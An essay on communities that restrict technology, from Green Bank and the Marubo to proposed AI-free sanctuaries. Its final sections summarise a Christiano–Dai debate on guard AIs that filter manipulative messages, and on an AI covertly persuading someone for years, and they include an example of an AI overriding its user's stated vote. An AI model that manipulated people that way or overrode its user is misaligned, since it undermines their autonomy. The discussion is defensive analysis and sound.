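Green Bank is better evidence about how long a restriction lasts when the people living under it don't share its purpose. The restriction mainly benefits astronomers, most of whom live elsewhere, although the observatory did give the town land and help it set up a school and library. Shared faith doesn't guarantee obedience either, since some Amish hide phones, but an Amish member can object to a rule at the council service. The people of Green Bank had no such meeting, and they kept breaking the rule until the observatory gave in and changed it.

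### The Marubo and Starlink

About 2,000 Marubo live along rivers in the Javari Valley, in the far west of the Brazilian Amazon. Distance used to protect them from outside influence more than any rule did, but they were never completely isolated. In the 1960s Sebastião Marubo was one of the first to live outside the forest, and he returned with a boat motor that cut some journeys from weeks to days, according to The New York Times' *The Internet's Final Frontier*. The internet was not completely new to them either. 404 Media points out that the change was a constant connection in the villages themselves.

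Marubo leaders asked for the internet connection. They turned to Sebastião's son Enoque, who has divided his life between the forest and the city. In 2022 Elon Musk visited Brazil to announce the arrival of Starlink, his company's satellite internet service. Enoque and Flora Dutra, a Brazilian activist, wrote letters asking for help. Allyson Reneau, an American philanthropist, reportedly donated 20 Starlink units, according to *What Happens When a Remote Amazon Tribe Gets Access to the Internet?*.

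Jack Nicas of The New York Times described the results in June 2024, about nine months later. Tsainama Marubo, aged 73, told him everyone had been happy when the internet arrived, but things had since got worse. Alfredo Marubo, who leads an association of villages, was the sharpest critic. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2024), he feared that the Marubo would lose knowledge they pass down by word of mouth, and said people were so connected that they sometimes didn't talk to their own families. He was most upset that young men were sharing pornographic videos in group chats. Some leaders had told him they had seen more aggressive sexual behaviour, a serious claim that passed through two other people before it was printed. A father of three worried about his children playing shooting games.

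Enoque had a more practical complaint. In the village, he said, people who don't hunt, fish and plant don't eat, and the internet had disrupted the routine so badly that it was harmful. The New York Times (2024) reports that the leaders decided to switch it on for two hours in the morning, five hours in the evening and all day on Sunday. They did not intend to give it up. After a venomous snake bite, a village used to relay a radio message through several others to reach the authorities, but now it can call for a helicopter at once. Enoque said this had already saved lives. All That's Interesting quotes him as expecting "much more benefit than harm", at least for now.

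The timetable still allows 42 hours online from Monday to Saturday, plus Sunday. It protects the working day, which was Enoque's worry, but does almost nothing about pornography, games or families that don't talk, since teenagers can find the same things in the evening. It is easy to enforce because a whole village shares one antenna, which the leaders can switch off. They don't have to guess who is carrying a phone, as an Amish bishop does. French abbots who cut the monastery's connection at night have the same advantage. The Marubo leaders would lose it if satellites connected directly to ordinary phones in the valley, as Starlink's already do elsewhere.

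Other outlets soon reduced the article to its paragraph on pornography. The website TMZ ran a headline that Starlink had left a remote tribe "Addicted To Porn". Nicas wrote a second article saying that the Marubo were not addicted and that his first had never suggested they were. In 2025 the Marubo sued The New York Times, TMZ and Yahoo for defamation in Los Angeles. They are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Brazilian tribe sues New York Times*. Nicas says he spent a week with the Marubo, but they claim in their suit that he was in the village for less than 48 hours, too little time to understand it, as First Amendment Watch reports.

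Enoque and Dutra are among the plaintiffs, according to the French blogger BRAISES DU CHAOS. Enoque's decision to sue fits well enough with his calling the internet's effects detrimental in the story at issue. By his account, the Marubo wanted the internet for good reasons, found that it was interfering with their work, and changed the hours within months. The Lancaster Amish took about ten years to decide about the telephone. The Times reported the new hours, but the headlines that followed left out this evidence that the Marubo were managing the problem themselves.

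How much the internet changed Marubo life is still unclear. Nobody seems to have measured anything before the antennas arrived, and the published accounts come from a handful of people, several of them leaders with a stake in how the decision looks. Selection is also still a problem, because the villages got Starlink when some of their leaders wanted it. Other outsiders were putting pressure on the Marubo at the same time. Santos (2026), in *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários*, reports that federal prosecutors are investigating people who enter the territory without permission, bringing a risk of disease and religious pressure on Marubo customs. Such visitors could influence people more quickly than phones do, and switching off the antennas would not keep them out.

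### Paying people to leave Facebook

In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people who are willing to disconnect and randomly choose which of them do. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the disconnection.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% asked for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random subset of that group to deactivate in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

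Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Their knowledge of the news was 0.19 standard deviations lower, enough to move the same person down to about the 42nd percentile. Their views on policy became less polarised, but they disliked the other party about as much as before. Weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group.

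A much larger trial found less political change. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and randomised 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated for the six weeks before the presidential election and the others for one week. Deactivation had close to zero effect on polarisation, both in views on issues and in feelings about the other party. Leaving Facebook had no clear effect on overall political knowledge, but it seems to have reduced knowledge of general news and may have made people less likely to believe false stories circulating online. Deactivation also reduced political participation, mainly online. In a later paper on the same trial, the researchers reported that emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for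 Instagram, less than the 2018 trial had suggested.

The 2018 drop in polarisation may have been partly luck, or a presidential campaign may reach people through so many other channels that losing one hardly matters. If the second explanation is right, a sanctuary that blocked only one channel would accomplish little.

The 2018 trial also has a selection problem, though a milder one. It doesn't show how leaving Facebook would have affected the 39% who wanted $102 or more to do so, who are presumably the people most attached to it. The results apply to people who would leave for a modest payment, while a sanctuary would probably attract people who would leave for nothing.

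### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a broader restriction in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. Their 467 participants installed an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and use ordinary computers. This made their smartphones similar to kosher phones. Half the participants started at once, while the other half served as the comparison group for two weeks before starting.

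Average phone use fell from a little over five hours a day to under three. Participants reported better mental health and well-being, and their sustained attention, measured by a computer test, improved by about as much as if they had been ten years younger. Some of the improvement seems to have come from what people did with the extra time, such as exercising, being outdoors and meeting others in person.

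The attention result is the most interesting for a sanctuary, because careful thinking needs attention and a person can't raise a test score just by expecting to feel better. The mood reports are weaker evidence, because everyone knew whether their phone was blocked and people who sign up for a trial like this tend to think phones are bad for them.

The study's widely repeated finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes is much weaker evidence for the block than it appears. If the block did nothing and each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 87.5% of participants (1 − 0.5³) would still improve on at least one. The outcomes are related, which lowers that number somewhat, but the averages are still much better evidence than the 91%.

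Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, even though they had all volunteered and could still use a laptop. A group that relies on individual willpower should expect most of its members to lapse within two weeks.

### Going without AI

No published trial seems to have asked people to give up AI for weeks and then measured how they reason about moral or political questions. Experiments on AI persuasion instead add conversations with AI, and their participants may already have many. One of the longest trials of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and randomised how they talked to ChatGPT. Every participant used it, so the trial can't show what four weeks without it would have done.

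The nearest evidence comes from experiments on learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

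This supports the Haredi and monastic view that the labour of study matters, at least for algebra. It also suggests that newcomers to a sanctuary might at first reason worse than people who had never relied on AI, so a trial lasting a few weeks could make abstaining look harmful even if it helped in the long run. We can only guess whether moral reasoning weakens in the same way. If it does, the decline would be harder to notice, because people who let a chatbot do their algebra find out when they get a low mark, and nobody marks moral conclusions.

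Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass online blocks, which probably explains part of the recovery. Like the people of Green Bank, they had not chosen the restriction, but they began evading it within days rather than decades.

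### One person's absence and a whole group's

The trials measure the effects of leaving Facebook for a month while friends still use it. Those friends pass on news, but they also make plans on Facebook without the person who left. Neither would happen in a community where nobody used Facebook.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference between quitting social media alone and quitting together among about a thousand American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many of them were evidently on the platforms because the others were. If AI is similar, people might find it far easier to give up in a group than alone.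 It may not be, because a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends have never used one.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) provides some evidence on what happens when a technology reaches a whole group at once. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so the paper compares colleges that already had it with colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The gain from leaving Facebook in 2018 was about the same size, but the two are hard to compare because Facebook was a very different product in 2005.

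Time is another difference. A person who has been offline for four weeks still remembers what they read before and knows they will soon be back, but after ten years, most of what they know about the outside world will have come from people who have been away just as long. The gain in attention might grow with practice or fade as the novelty wears off. News knowledge would probably decline further, and a group that falls far enough behind may stop noticing which moral questions have come up since it left.

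None of these trials measured whether people reflected better. The people who left Facebook in 2018 became both less polarised and less informed. They may have escaped one-sided arguments and thought more calmly, or they may have heard fewer arguments of any kind, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

A trial could distinguish better reflection from mere resistance to persuasion. Researchers could randomise whole student residences to go without AI for a term or keep using it, then give everyone a set of moral arguments, some sound and some with a flaw that philosophers of different views agree on. If the residents without AI changed their minds more often than the others for the sound arguments and less often for the flawed ones, they would be reflecting better. If they changed their minds less often for both, they would only have become harder to persuade.

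## Plans for new communities that opt out of AI

Nobody seems to have founded a lasting settlement to get away from AI, though a small one could easily exist without publicity. So far the idea appears mainly in essays, a novel, a few requests to employers and one vetoed city ordinance. The proposals range from holding a public conversation to setting aside territory where advanced machines may not go.

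### From a public conversation to a separate territory

The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where people living 5,000 years from now use it for each culture's choice of which technologies to adopt. Brian Boyd applies the word to AI in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis. He wants communities to decide first what kind of life they want, then which uses of AI would serve it, and to give up the rest.

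Boyd doesn't think an AI company can do this on everyone's behalf. His main example is a project, partly funded by OpenAI, in which researchers used a chatbot to ask about 500 people what values should guide its answers to hard moral questions. In a test, one researcher posed as a parent whose son refused to take his Ritalin, and the chatbot suggested thinking about what a good day at school would look like for the boy. Boyd might tell another father that the boy is right and should leave that school, but he doubts that OpenAI would ever let ChatGPT give that advice.

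A group of parents could start practising Amistics next week, but Boyd admits that many decisions fall to groups with too little in common to make them. A suburb has no equivalent of the Ordnung that an Amish district can use to judge a new tool. One of his remedies is to build a separate AI for each moral tradition, and to have chatbots decline certain moral questions until the user names the tradition the answer should come from. This would help keep traditions distinct, but it could trap people who are unsure of their own. Malki, the young woman who left her Hasidic community, might have got only the answer she grew up with if she had named the one tradition she knew.

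In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests something more modest, an "Amish-inspired conversation" among scholars and writers about what they want from AI. He had given Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, his lab's paper on the size of YouTube. It produced a good abstract and a ten-minute podcast, and when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media. He could imagine relying on such a tool, which worried him because students who used it might never learn to read and synthesise for themselves. Unlike the Amish, whose conversation ends in a rule that members have vowed to keep, scholars have made no vow to follow what they decide.

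Other people want legal protection for individuals who refuse to use AI. In Front Porch Republic's *The Exemption Option*, the historian Elizabeth Stice argues for religious exemptions from some uses of AI in businesses, schools and government services. She wants objectors to agree on a short statement of belief, since a movement is more likely to win recognition than individuals acting alone. *AI and the Workplace* (Sargeant, Tapuro and VanFleteren, 2026), a law firm's advice to employers, reports that some American employees have already asked to be excused from using AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects an employee's sincere religious belief even if her church doesn't share it. A Catholic can therefore object to using AI at work even though Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, does not tell Catholics to avoid it.

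Since the 2023 Supreme Court case *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer who refuses a worker's religious request to be excused from using AI has to show that granting it would substantially increase costs. This protection will probably weaken as AI improves. Excusing one bookkeeper costs a firm little if AI makes her colleagues 10% faster. But if AI lets them do five times as much work, the firm gets a fifth as much work from her as from them for the same pay. Sargeant and colleagues list measurable productivity loss as one of the grounds for refusing a request.

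Bill Gates predicted on the Decoder podcast that a lot of humanity "may choose not to live at the technological frontier" because of what people get from helping each other, Harding reported in The Daily Wire in October 2026. Gates acknowledged that groups like the Amish have not been large. A plan for a new community would need more than this prediction, including who would own the land and how residents would support themselves.

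In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a dozen futures with advanced AI. The "libertarian utopia" sets aside land for human-only zones, which exclude machines with human-level intelligence or more. Elsewhere, such machines live among people or by themselves. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, credits property rights with keeping the peace between people and machines. In another scenario, "reversion", all of humanity returns to an Amish style of life so that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A sanctuary is closer to the human-only zone, because it doesn't require everyone else to join.

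The nearest thing to such a zone in 2026 is an ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana. On 4 November the city council voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits. Sandweiss (2026), in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, explains that the term covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" and able to improve itself. Residents can therefore still use chatbots, and Dave Rollo, the councilmember who introduced the ordinance, has praised the AI that local businesses and Indiana University use.

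Bloomington Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the city's AI superintelligence ban on 19 November, though six of the nine councilmembers could override her. Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that she doubted the city's legal authority and asked how it could enforce a ban without monitoring private digital activity. A sanctuary would face the same enforcement problem. A church can at least rely on its members' promises, or ask them to report one another, as the Satmar Rebbe did, but a city governs people who have made no such promises.

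### Refusing AI and being unaffected by it

A person can refuse to use AI, but she has little control over whether other people's use of it changes her beliefs and choices. Heilweil argues in *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution* that employers, sellers and online platforms will make the decision about AI for most people. She adds that non-users often won't notice, because AI companies are so keen to sell to businesses and governments.

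Suppose 150 adults live in a village that bans AI, and nobody breaks the ban. They buy seed and schoolbooks, vote in county elections and receive visitors on Sundays.

If a seed dealer's software drops a slow-selling variety of bean, the village will plant a different one next spring. This counts as AI persuasion in the broad sense because AI has changed a choice, but it has little effect on anyone's moral views. Schoolbooks matter more, because if the publisher drafted the history book with a language model, the village's children will learn from that model every day without using a computer.

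Suppose the county plans a road past the village. An official asks an AI assistant to draft some options, and three of them reach the ballot, each a different route for the road. "Power lies with those who are able to determine what the alternatives are", the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre wrote in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes. The villagers can discuss the three routes for weeks without using any AI and still never consider not building the road.

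The visitors have talked to their own assistants about the road, and over the year their average support for it has risen by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose each villager revises her opinion once a month, giving 95% weight to the village's current opinion and 5% to the visitors'. The village's support rises by half a point after the first month, 4.6 points after a year and 9.5 points after five years. Talking mostly to one another slows the villagers' drift but can't stop it, because the neighbours they rely on are drifting too.

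Now suppose each villager also keeps 20% of the weight on her own original reasons, leaving 75% for the village and 5% for visitors. The village then settles a fifth of the way towards the visitors:

5 ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.2

It moves 2 points and stays there. The weights are invented, but the model is common in research on social influence, and it suggests that members' attachment to their own reasons protects a group better than talking mainly among themselves does. A village could encourage this attachment by having people write down what they think, and why, before the visitors arrive. The risk is that people who hold too strongly to their original reasons will resist good arguments as much as bad ones.

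Second-hand influence is probably weaker than a conversation with the AI itself. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much text it could produce. A visitor will remember only a few of the AI's arguments, and can repeat them to residents only until he goes home in the evening.

An AI assistant's influence is harder to recognise when it reaches villagers through other people. If the doctor, the seed dealer and somebody's cousin all make the same point about a road, a villager will reasonably assume they reached it separately. If all three got it from the same assistant, she has heard one opinion three times. Someone who uses the assistant herself at least knows where the point came from. The villagers could ask visitors where they heard something, but the visitors may not know.

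### Whether communities are freer than individuals to refuse

Matthew Schultz, a rabbinical student writing in the Jewish Journal, calls the individual a "sitting duck" for market forces and manipulative algorithms. He argues that communities that follow a shared code get to choose their technology. He thinks Haredim are far freer than other people in this respect, because they at least know and trust the rabbis who forbid them smartphones, while strangers at technology companies shape everyone else's habits.

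He seems right about tools that people use mainly because others do, such as TikTok among the American students who would have paid to have everyone at their college give it up. Boyd makes the same point about parents, who find it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one. People relying on their own willpower did badly in the trial that blocked mobile internet.

The argument applies less well to chatbots, because a member has reasons to use one alone and could probably do so without being caught. A community also cannot stop its bank or seed dealer from using AI. An individual may even have an advantage over the community here, because an American employee with a religious objection has a legal claim against her employer, while a village has none against its suppliers.

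A community's rule makes refusing a technology easier for members who want to refuse it and using it harder for those who don't, so it also matters whose freedom Schultz is counting. Malki was not free to use the internet because her community had rejected it. Schultz partly concedes this when he writes that there is a reason he isn't Haredi. He puts away his phone and laptop on the Sabbath, but he does so in company and can stop whenever he likes. Heilweil also ends with the Sabbath, as a way to remember what it is like to live in one's own brain. It is the least demanding measure in any of these proposals, but it leaves people exposed to an AI assistant on the other six days of the week.

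### MacIntyre, Nozick, Kukathas and Okin

Political philosophers debated separate communities long before chatbots, and MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) comes closest to arguing for a sanctuary. MacIntyre argues that modern people use moral words from older traditions without the shared beliefs that once gave those words meaning, which is why disputes about war or abortion never end. In his view, people reason well about morality only among others who agree on enough to tell when an argument has succeeded. He ends by calling for local communities that can sustain moral life through "the new dark ages" and hoping for another St. Benedict, though a very different one.

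MacIntyre's later book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) gives a reason for such communities to stay in contact with outsiders. A tradition sometimes runs into a problem it can't solve by its own standards. Its members may then discover that a rival tradition solves the problem and explains why theirs could not. A community that never encounters a rival tradition cannot make this discovery.

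In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are too different for any one society to be best for all of them. He concluded that the best arrangement is a framework in which people can start communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. A community could impose rules that no state could fairly impose on everyone, as long as its members joined voluntarily. Under this framework, one village could ban AI while another relied heavily on its advice, and people would learn from watching both.

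In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas defends groups that are much less voluntary than this. He thinks a group's authority rests on its members' willingness to go along with it, so their essential right is to leave. He also thinks outsiders shouldn't force the group to be liberal internally. A member who leaves may lose nearly everything, but Kukathas does not think this makes her unfree to go. In a 1992 essay, he argued that people who leave need a wider society that is open to them, a condition that matters more now than it did then.

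Susan Moller Okin replied to this kind of argument in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). She pointed out that in many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to expect a subordinate place. The people with the most to gain from leaving are therefore often the least able to leave. They also have less influence if they stay, because leaders listen more carefully to people who might leave.

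Malki's case supports both Kukathas and Okin. She left, as Kukathas would expect, but her upbringing had made her too frightened to ask for help, and an early marriage would have made leaving much harder. Okin seems clearly right on the facts. Kukathas is more persuasive about the remedy, because a state strong enough to guarantee a real exit could also use its inspectors to impose its own views. If the inspectors took advice from an AI, they would become another permitted channel for AI influence. It might be safer for the state to check only a few things, such as whether an 18-year-old can read, has some money and knows whom to call, and to stay out of what the community teaches about right and wrong.

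### Children who never chose the sanctuary

Children born in a sanctuary, unlike its founders, do not know what they are giving up by living without AI. Nozick recognized this problem but did not solve it. He wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, although their parents may think it important that they don't. The Supreme Court largely sided with the parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, but those parents were Amish and were trying to hand down a faith. Parents who founded a sanctuary so that people could change their minds for good reasons could hardly object if their own children changed their minds about living there.

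At 18 she would be worse off than an Amish boy with a trade. Employers would expect her to direct AI systems all day, but she would never have used one or practiced resisting its influence. If she left, she might consult an AI assistant about everything because she knew nobody, and come under the influence her parents had feared, with less protection than her cousins in town.

Okin's argument applies to the cousins too. A boy who has had an AI companion since age four and an AI tutor since age six has not chosen that life either, and may find it hard to imagine another. Even if he can, he has nowhere to go if every community uses AI. The sanctuary would give him somewhere to go, which is a reason for outsiders to tolerate it, and perhaps help pay for it, even if they never want to live there.

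A year-long exchange at about age 16, with village teenagers living with families outside and outside teenagers taking their places, would help both groups. Amish teenagers get part of this experience during Rumspringa, although they mostly stay among Amish friends. A year is long enough for an AI assistant to change what a teenager thinks, and some would not come back. But those who did would have compared the two ways of life, and the outside teenagers would raise questions the villagers had stopped asking. Small children are a simpler case, because keeping a five-year-old away from chatbots is ordinary parenting and she can catch up later.

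### What the host society would have to keep providing

Any of these communities would need land, an income, medicine, legal toleration and defence. The Amish get all of them on fairly good terms, partly because they are a small group with useful things to sell.

Income is the most obvious problem. Harding quotes Gates as expecting robots that can build houses, grow food and do surgery, so that most goods and services will no longer need human labour. A village that sells 1,000 tables a year at $800 takes in $800,000. If robots bring the price of a similar table down to $200, the village takes in $200,000, unless enough buyers will pay extra for human work. Much of what the village buys would also get cheaper, so it might not be poorer overall. Land is the exception, because robots can't make more of it and data centres compete for it. Property tax also tends to follow land prices. The founders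 would benefit from owning their land outright and holding savings that grow with the outside economy, which may mean owning shares in AI companies.

The same change would undermine Kukathas's condition for leaving. A Hutterite who leaves today can find work on a farm or a building site. If employers no longer need people, someone who leaves a sanctuary will depend on whatever income the state pays its citizens, and on whether the state counts her as a citizen after 20 years of paying little tax.

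Medicine would test the rule against AI most often. The village could accept a hospital's use of AI to read a scan but refuse AI advice on whether to prolong a dying parent's life. But the same doctor delivers the scan result and the advice, often in one conversation, and she may not separate her own opinion from the AI's output.

Legal toleration depends on the beliefs of the host society, which AI may also be changing. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is optimistic about liberal institutions. It compares people who now want radical change because of AI with Marx, who correctly saw dangerous trends in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a new system could stop them. Institutions such as property rights and freedom of contract helped produce industrial growth and kept the early industrial nations from the worst outcomes. If the same happens with AI, a sanctuary with a valid deed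 should be fairly secure.

The comparison is encouraging, but industrial nations needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people a good deal of bargaining power. If Gates's forecast is right, ordinary people would lose much of that power. Property rights have also been least reliable for separate communities whose land a stronger neighbour wanted. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and their allies. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877.

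Tegmark's human-only zones would be in a weaker position than the Lakota, because their neighbours would be more intelligent as well as better armed. Those neighbours might have good reasons to respect property, such as wanting others to respect their own, but the zones' residents could not force them to.

Residents of a human-only zone also could not be sure that their opinions were their own. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, people build a superintelligent "Gatekeeper" whose only task is to prevent a rival superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. He suggests it might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. People living under it could be proud of running their own affairs, and avoid advanced AI on principle, because the Gatekeeper had led them to feel that way. To find out whether this had happened, they would probably need help from a system about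 as capable as the Gatekeeper, which the rules of a human-only zone would keep out.

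## Alignment researchers on groups guarded by their own AI

Some alignment researchers imagine a person, family or congregation relying on its own AI for protection instead of living in a human-only zone. The AI reads whatever arrives from outside and passes it on, blocks it or adds a warning. Haredi filters are an early but leaky version. The researchers mostly have in mind far more capable systems that reliably do what their users want, so the hard part is deciding what the AI should let through.

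Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this at length in 2021, in the comments on Christiano's short story about a future in which alignment fails. Christiano had remarked that by the time AI in the story was persuasive enough to cause serious trouble, most people never encountered hostile content. Dai asked how they avoided it, unless they had gone into an "info bubble" with trusted people and AIs and cut off everyone else. Dai thought that if many people were living like that, the story should say so, because it would surprise readers.

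### Deposits, liability and an AI that reads the message first

Christiano replied that he had no short answer, and that the world he imagined might or might not count as a bubble. He compared a manipulative message to a bullet. Most people are fairly safe from bullets because a state or a security firm controls the places where they spend their time and can hold someone responsible for injuries. An attacker also usually can't force a person to see a message. Christiano expected to ignore almost everything strangers sent him, because there would be too much to read. Anyone who wanted his attention would have to accept legal liability or leave a deposit, which they would lose if he judged on reflection that they had harmed him.

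Deposits could work even if the guard missed most attacks. Suppose each sender leaves $50, which they lose if the recipient's AI catches them manipulating. If it catches one manipulative message in ten, sometimes months later, each attempt costs the manipulator $5 on average, so a fraud that brings in $1 a message would lose money. But a government or a sect that wants converts may be willing to pay that much, and the deposit may keep out honest critics with unwelcome arguments who can't afford it.

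An AI would also read incoming messages before Christiano did, and tell him what effect the sender intended. To manipulate him, an attacker's AI has to predict that a certain message will make him do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn him. Christiano granted that the defender is at a disadvantage in some ways, but thought deposits and liability would partly make up for this.

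On this account, safety depends on having a guard AI about as good as the attacker's. Christiano expected people to vary in how careful they were, and thought those easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a while. A village that distrusted AI and relied on an old model to guard it could easily be among them. He thought the whole problem might be too hard for civilisation to handle, although he compared it to computer security and did not think it especially hard in principle.

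### What a manipulated opinion is worth

The guard can also help after a manipulative message has got through, by giving less weight to the opinion that message produced. In Christiano's simplest case, an AI acts for someone and aims to act on X, the judgement she would reach after thinking under ideal conditions. The AI can't observe X, so it uses her actual opinion, X′, to form its best guess about X, which he calls X″. An attacker who wants to change what the AI does sends her a message meant to distort X′, in the hope that X″ will shift too.

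Christiano argued that the attacker can't expect to move X″ in any particular direction if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent the message. The AI will treat her opinion as weaker evidence.

Suppose that Ruth's AI votes for her on whether her village should sell a field to a data-centre company. Let A be the claim that Ruth would favour the sale if she thought it through under ideal conditions. From what it knows of her, the AI gives A a probability of 0.6 before asking. If A is true, Ruth will say she favours the sale with probability 0.8. If A is false, she will still say so with probability 0.3. When she says she favours it, the AI's estimate becomes:

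(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80

Now the company sends Ruth a manipulative message, after which she would say she favours the sale with probability 0.95 if A is true and 0.9 if it is false. The AI knows about the message and its effect, so the same answer from her now gives:

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.57 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.61

| | Ruth says she favours the sale | Ruth says she opposes it | Average estimate |
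| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the message | 60% of the time, estimate 0.80 | 40% of the time, estimate 0.30 | 0.60 |
| With the message | 93% of the time, estimate 0.61 | 7% of the time, estimate 0.43 | 0.60 |

The average estimate is 0.6 either way, as Christiano said. If the AI hadn't known about the message, it would have believed what Ruth said, and its average estimate would have risen to about 0.77.

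But the company may still get the field. If the AI votes for the sale whenever its estimate is above 0.5, it does so 60% of the time without the message and 93% of the time with it. The message has made Ruth's opinion nearly useless as evidence, so the AI falls back on its starting guess, which happened to favor the company. An attacker who likes the AI's starting guess can therefore win by making the user's opinion uninformative. The AI could avoid this by relying on what Ruth thought before the message arrived, if somebody had asked her by then.

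Christiano listed some complications himself. Nobody has a definition of the ideal process that X depends on. Deferring to a user is also different from treating her opinion as evidence. (If Ruth says she favours the sale and her AI votes against it because it thinks someone has manipulated her, it is no longer leaving questions of value to her in any ordinary sense.) Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, so an attacker who knows more about those people than the guard does has an advantage.

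### Telling a manipulator from a friend

Dai worried about an attack that would look like friendship. He imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, without arousing suspicion and for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began to spread it. He asked how Christiano's AI would distinguish this from Dai himself talking to Christiano about morality.

Dai could think of one way for Christiano's AI to detect whether he had been manipulated. It could keep a model of what an unmanipulated Dai might naturally say, and flag anything that didn't fit. People change their minds, so the model would have to predict that too. But if Dai thought hard about something and honestly reached a conclusion the model had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and might get him blocked. He could easily decide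 to keep quiet.

Moral progress would then depend much less on what people thought than on what the filters predicted. A filter trained on respectable opinion in 1800 might well have flagged a planter who suddenly freed his slaves and wanted to tell his neighbours why. Dai added that bad models would be hard to replace, because anyone who proposed a better one might be trying to weaken the defences.

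Christiano said he would rather have the AI consider a message's likely effect than guess whether the speaker was malicious. If the message would lead him to believe something false, his AI could explain the error, and if it was a threat, his AI could help him respond as he had already decided to respond to threats. Dai answered that the false belief might be philosophical, with an error that neither Christiano nor his AI could find. People lack an agreed account of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, which Dai calls the problem of metaphilosophy.

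Christiano then considered an attacker who drafts several things a person might plausibly say and always sends the one that most favors the attacker's conclusion. Each remark is harmless by itself, but the slant adds up over many remarks. He thought a capable guard would notice this after a while, and an example with invented numbers gives some idea of when he is right.

Suppose an honest friend with no case to make says things that favour the conclusion half the time. A manipulator who picks the most favourable of four drafts can favour it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The manipulator is therefore about 540 times as likely as the friend to make ten favourable remarks in a row. After hearing ten such remarks, a guard that initially put the probability of manipulation at 1% should put it at about 84%.

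If the friend is right and has good reasons, so that 90% of what she honestly says favours the conclusion, ten favourable remarks in a row are only about 1.5 times as likely to come from the manipulator as from her. The guard has learned almost nothing. As Christiano put it, the attacker can see its discarded drafts and the defender can't. He thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the user and her AI don't, or when the user wants to leave the answer partly to those people. That covers much moral reflection, since people often change their moral views after hearing about someone else's experiences.

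### Postponing the argument

Christiano concluded that he and Dai were discussing different situations. He was thinking of people going about their ordinary business while someone tried to manipulate them. Dai was describing people trying to work out together what is right, when none of them could do it alone and some might be cheating. Christiano didn't expect people to do much of this during the events of his story, which take up very little calendar time. He wanted them to put off the hard moral questions until after the singularity, the burst of extremely fast technological change that he expected AI to bring.

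Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat anything from an untrusted source as evidence about what is good. With this rule, the AIs would no longer need to recognise bad philosophy. The Amish do something similar when they refuse a whole category of tools and work out the exceptions later.

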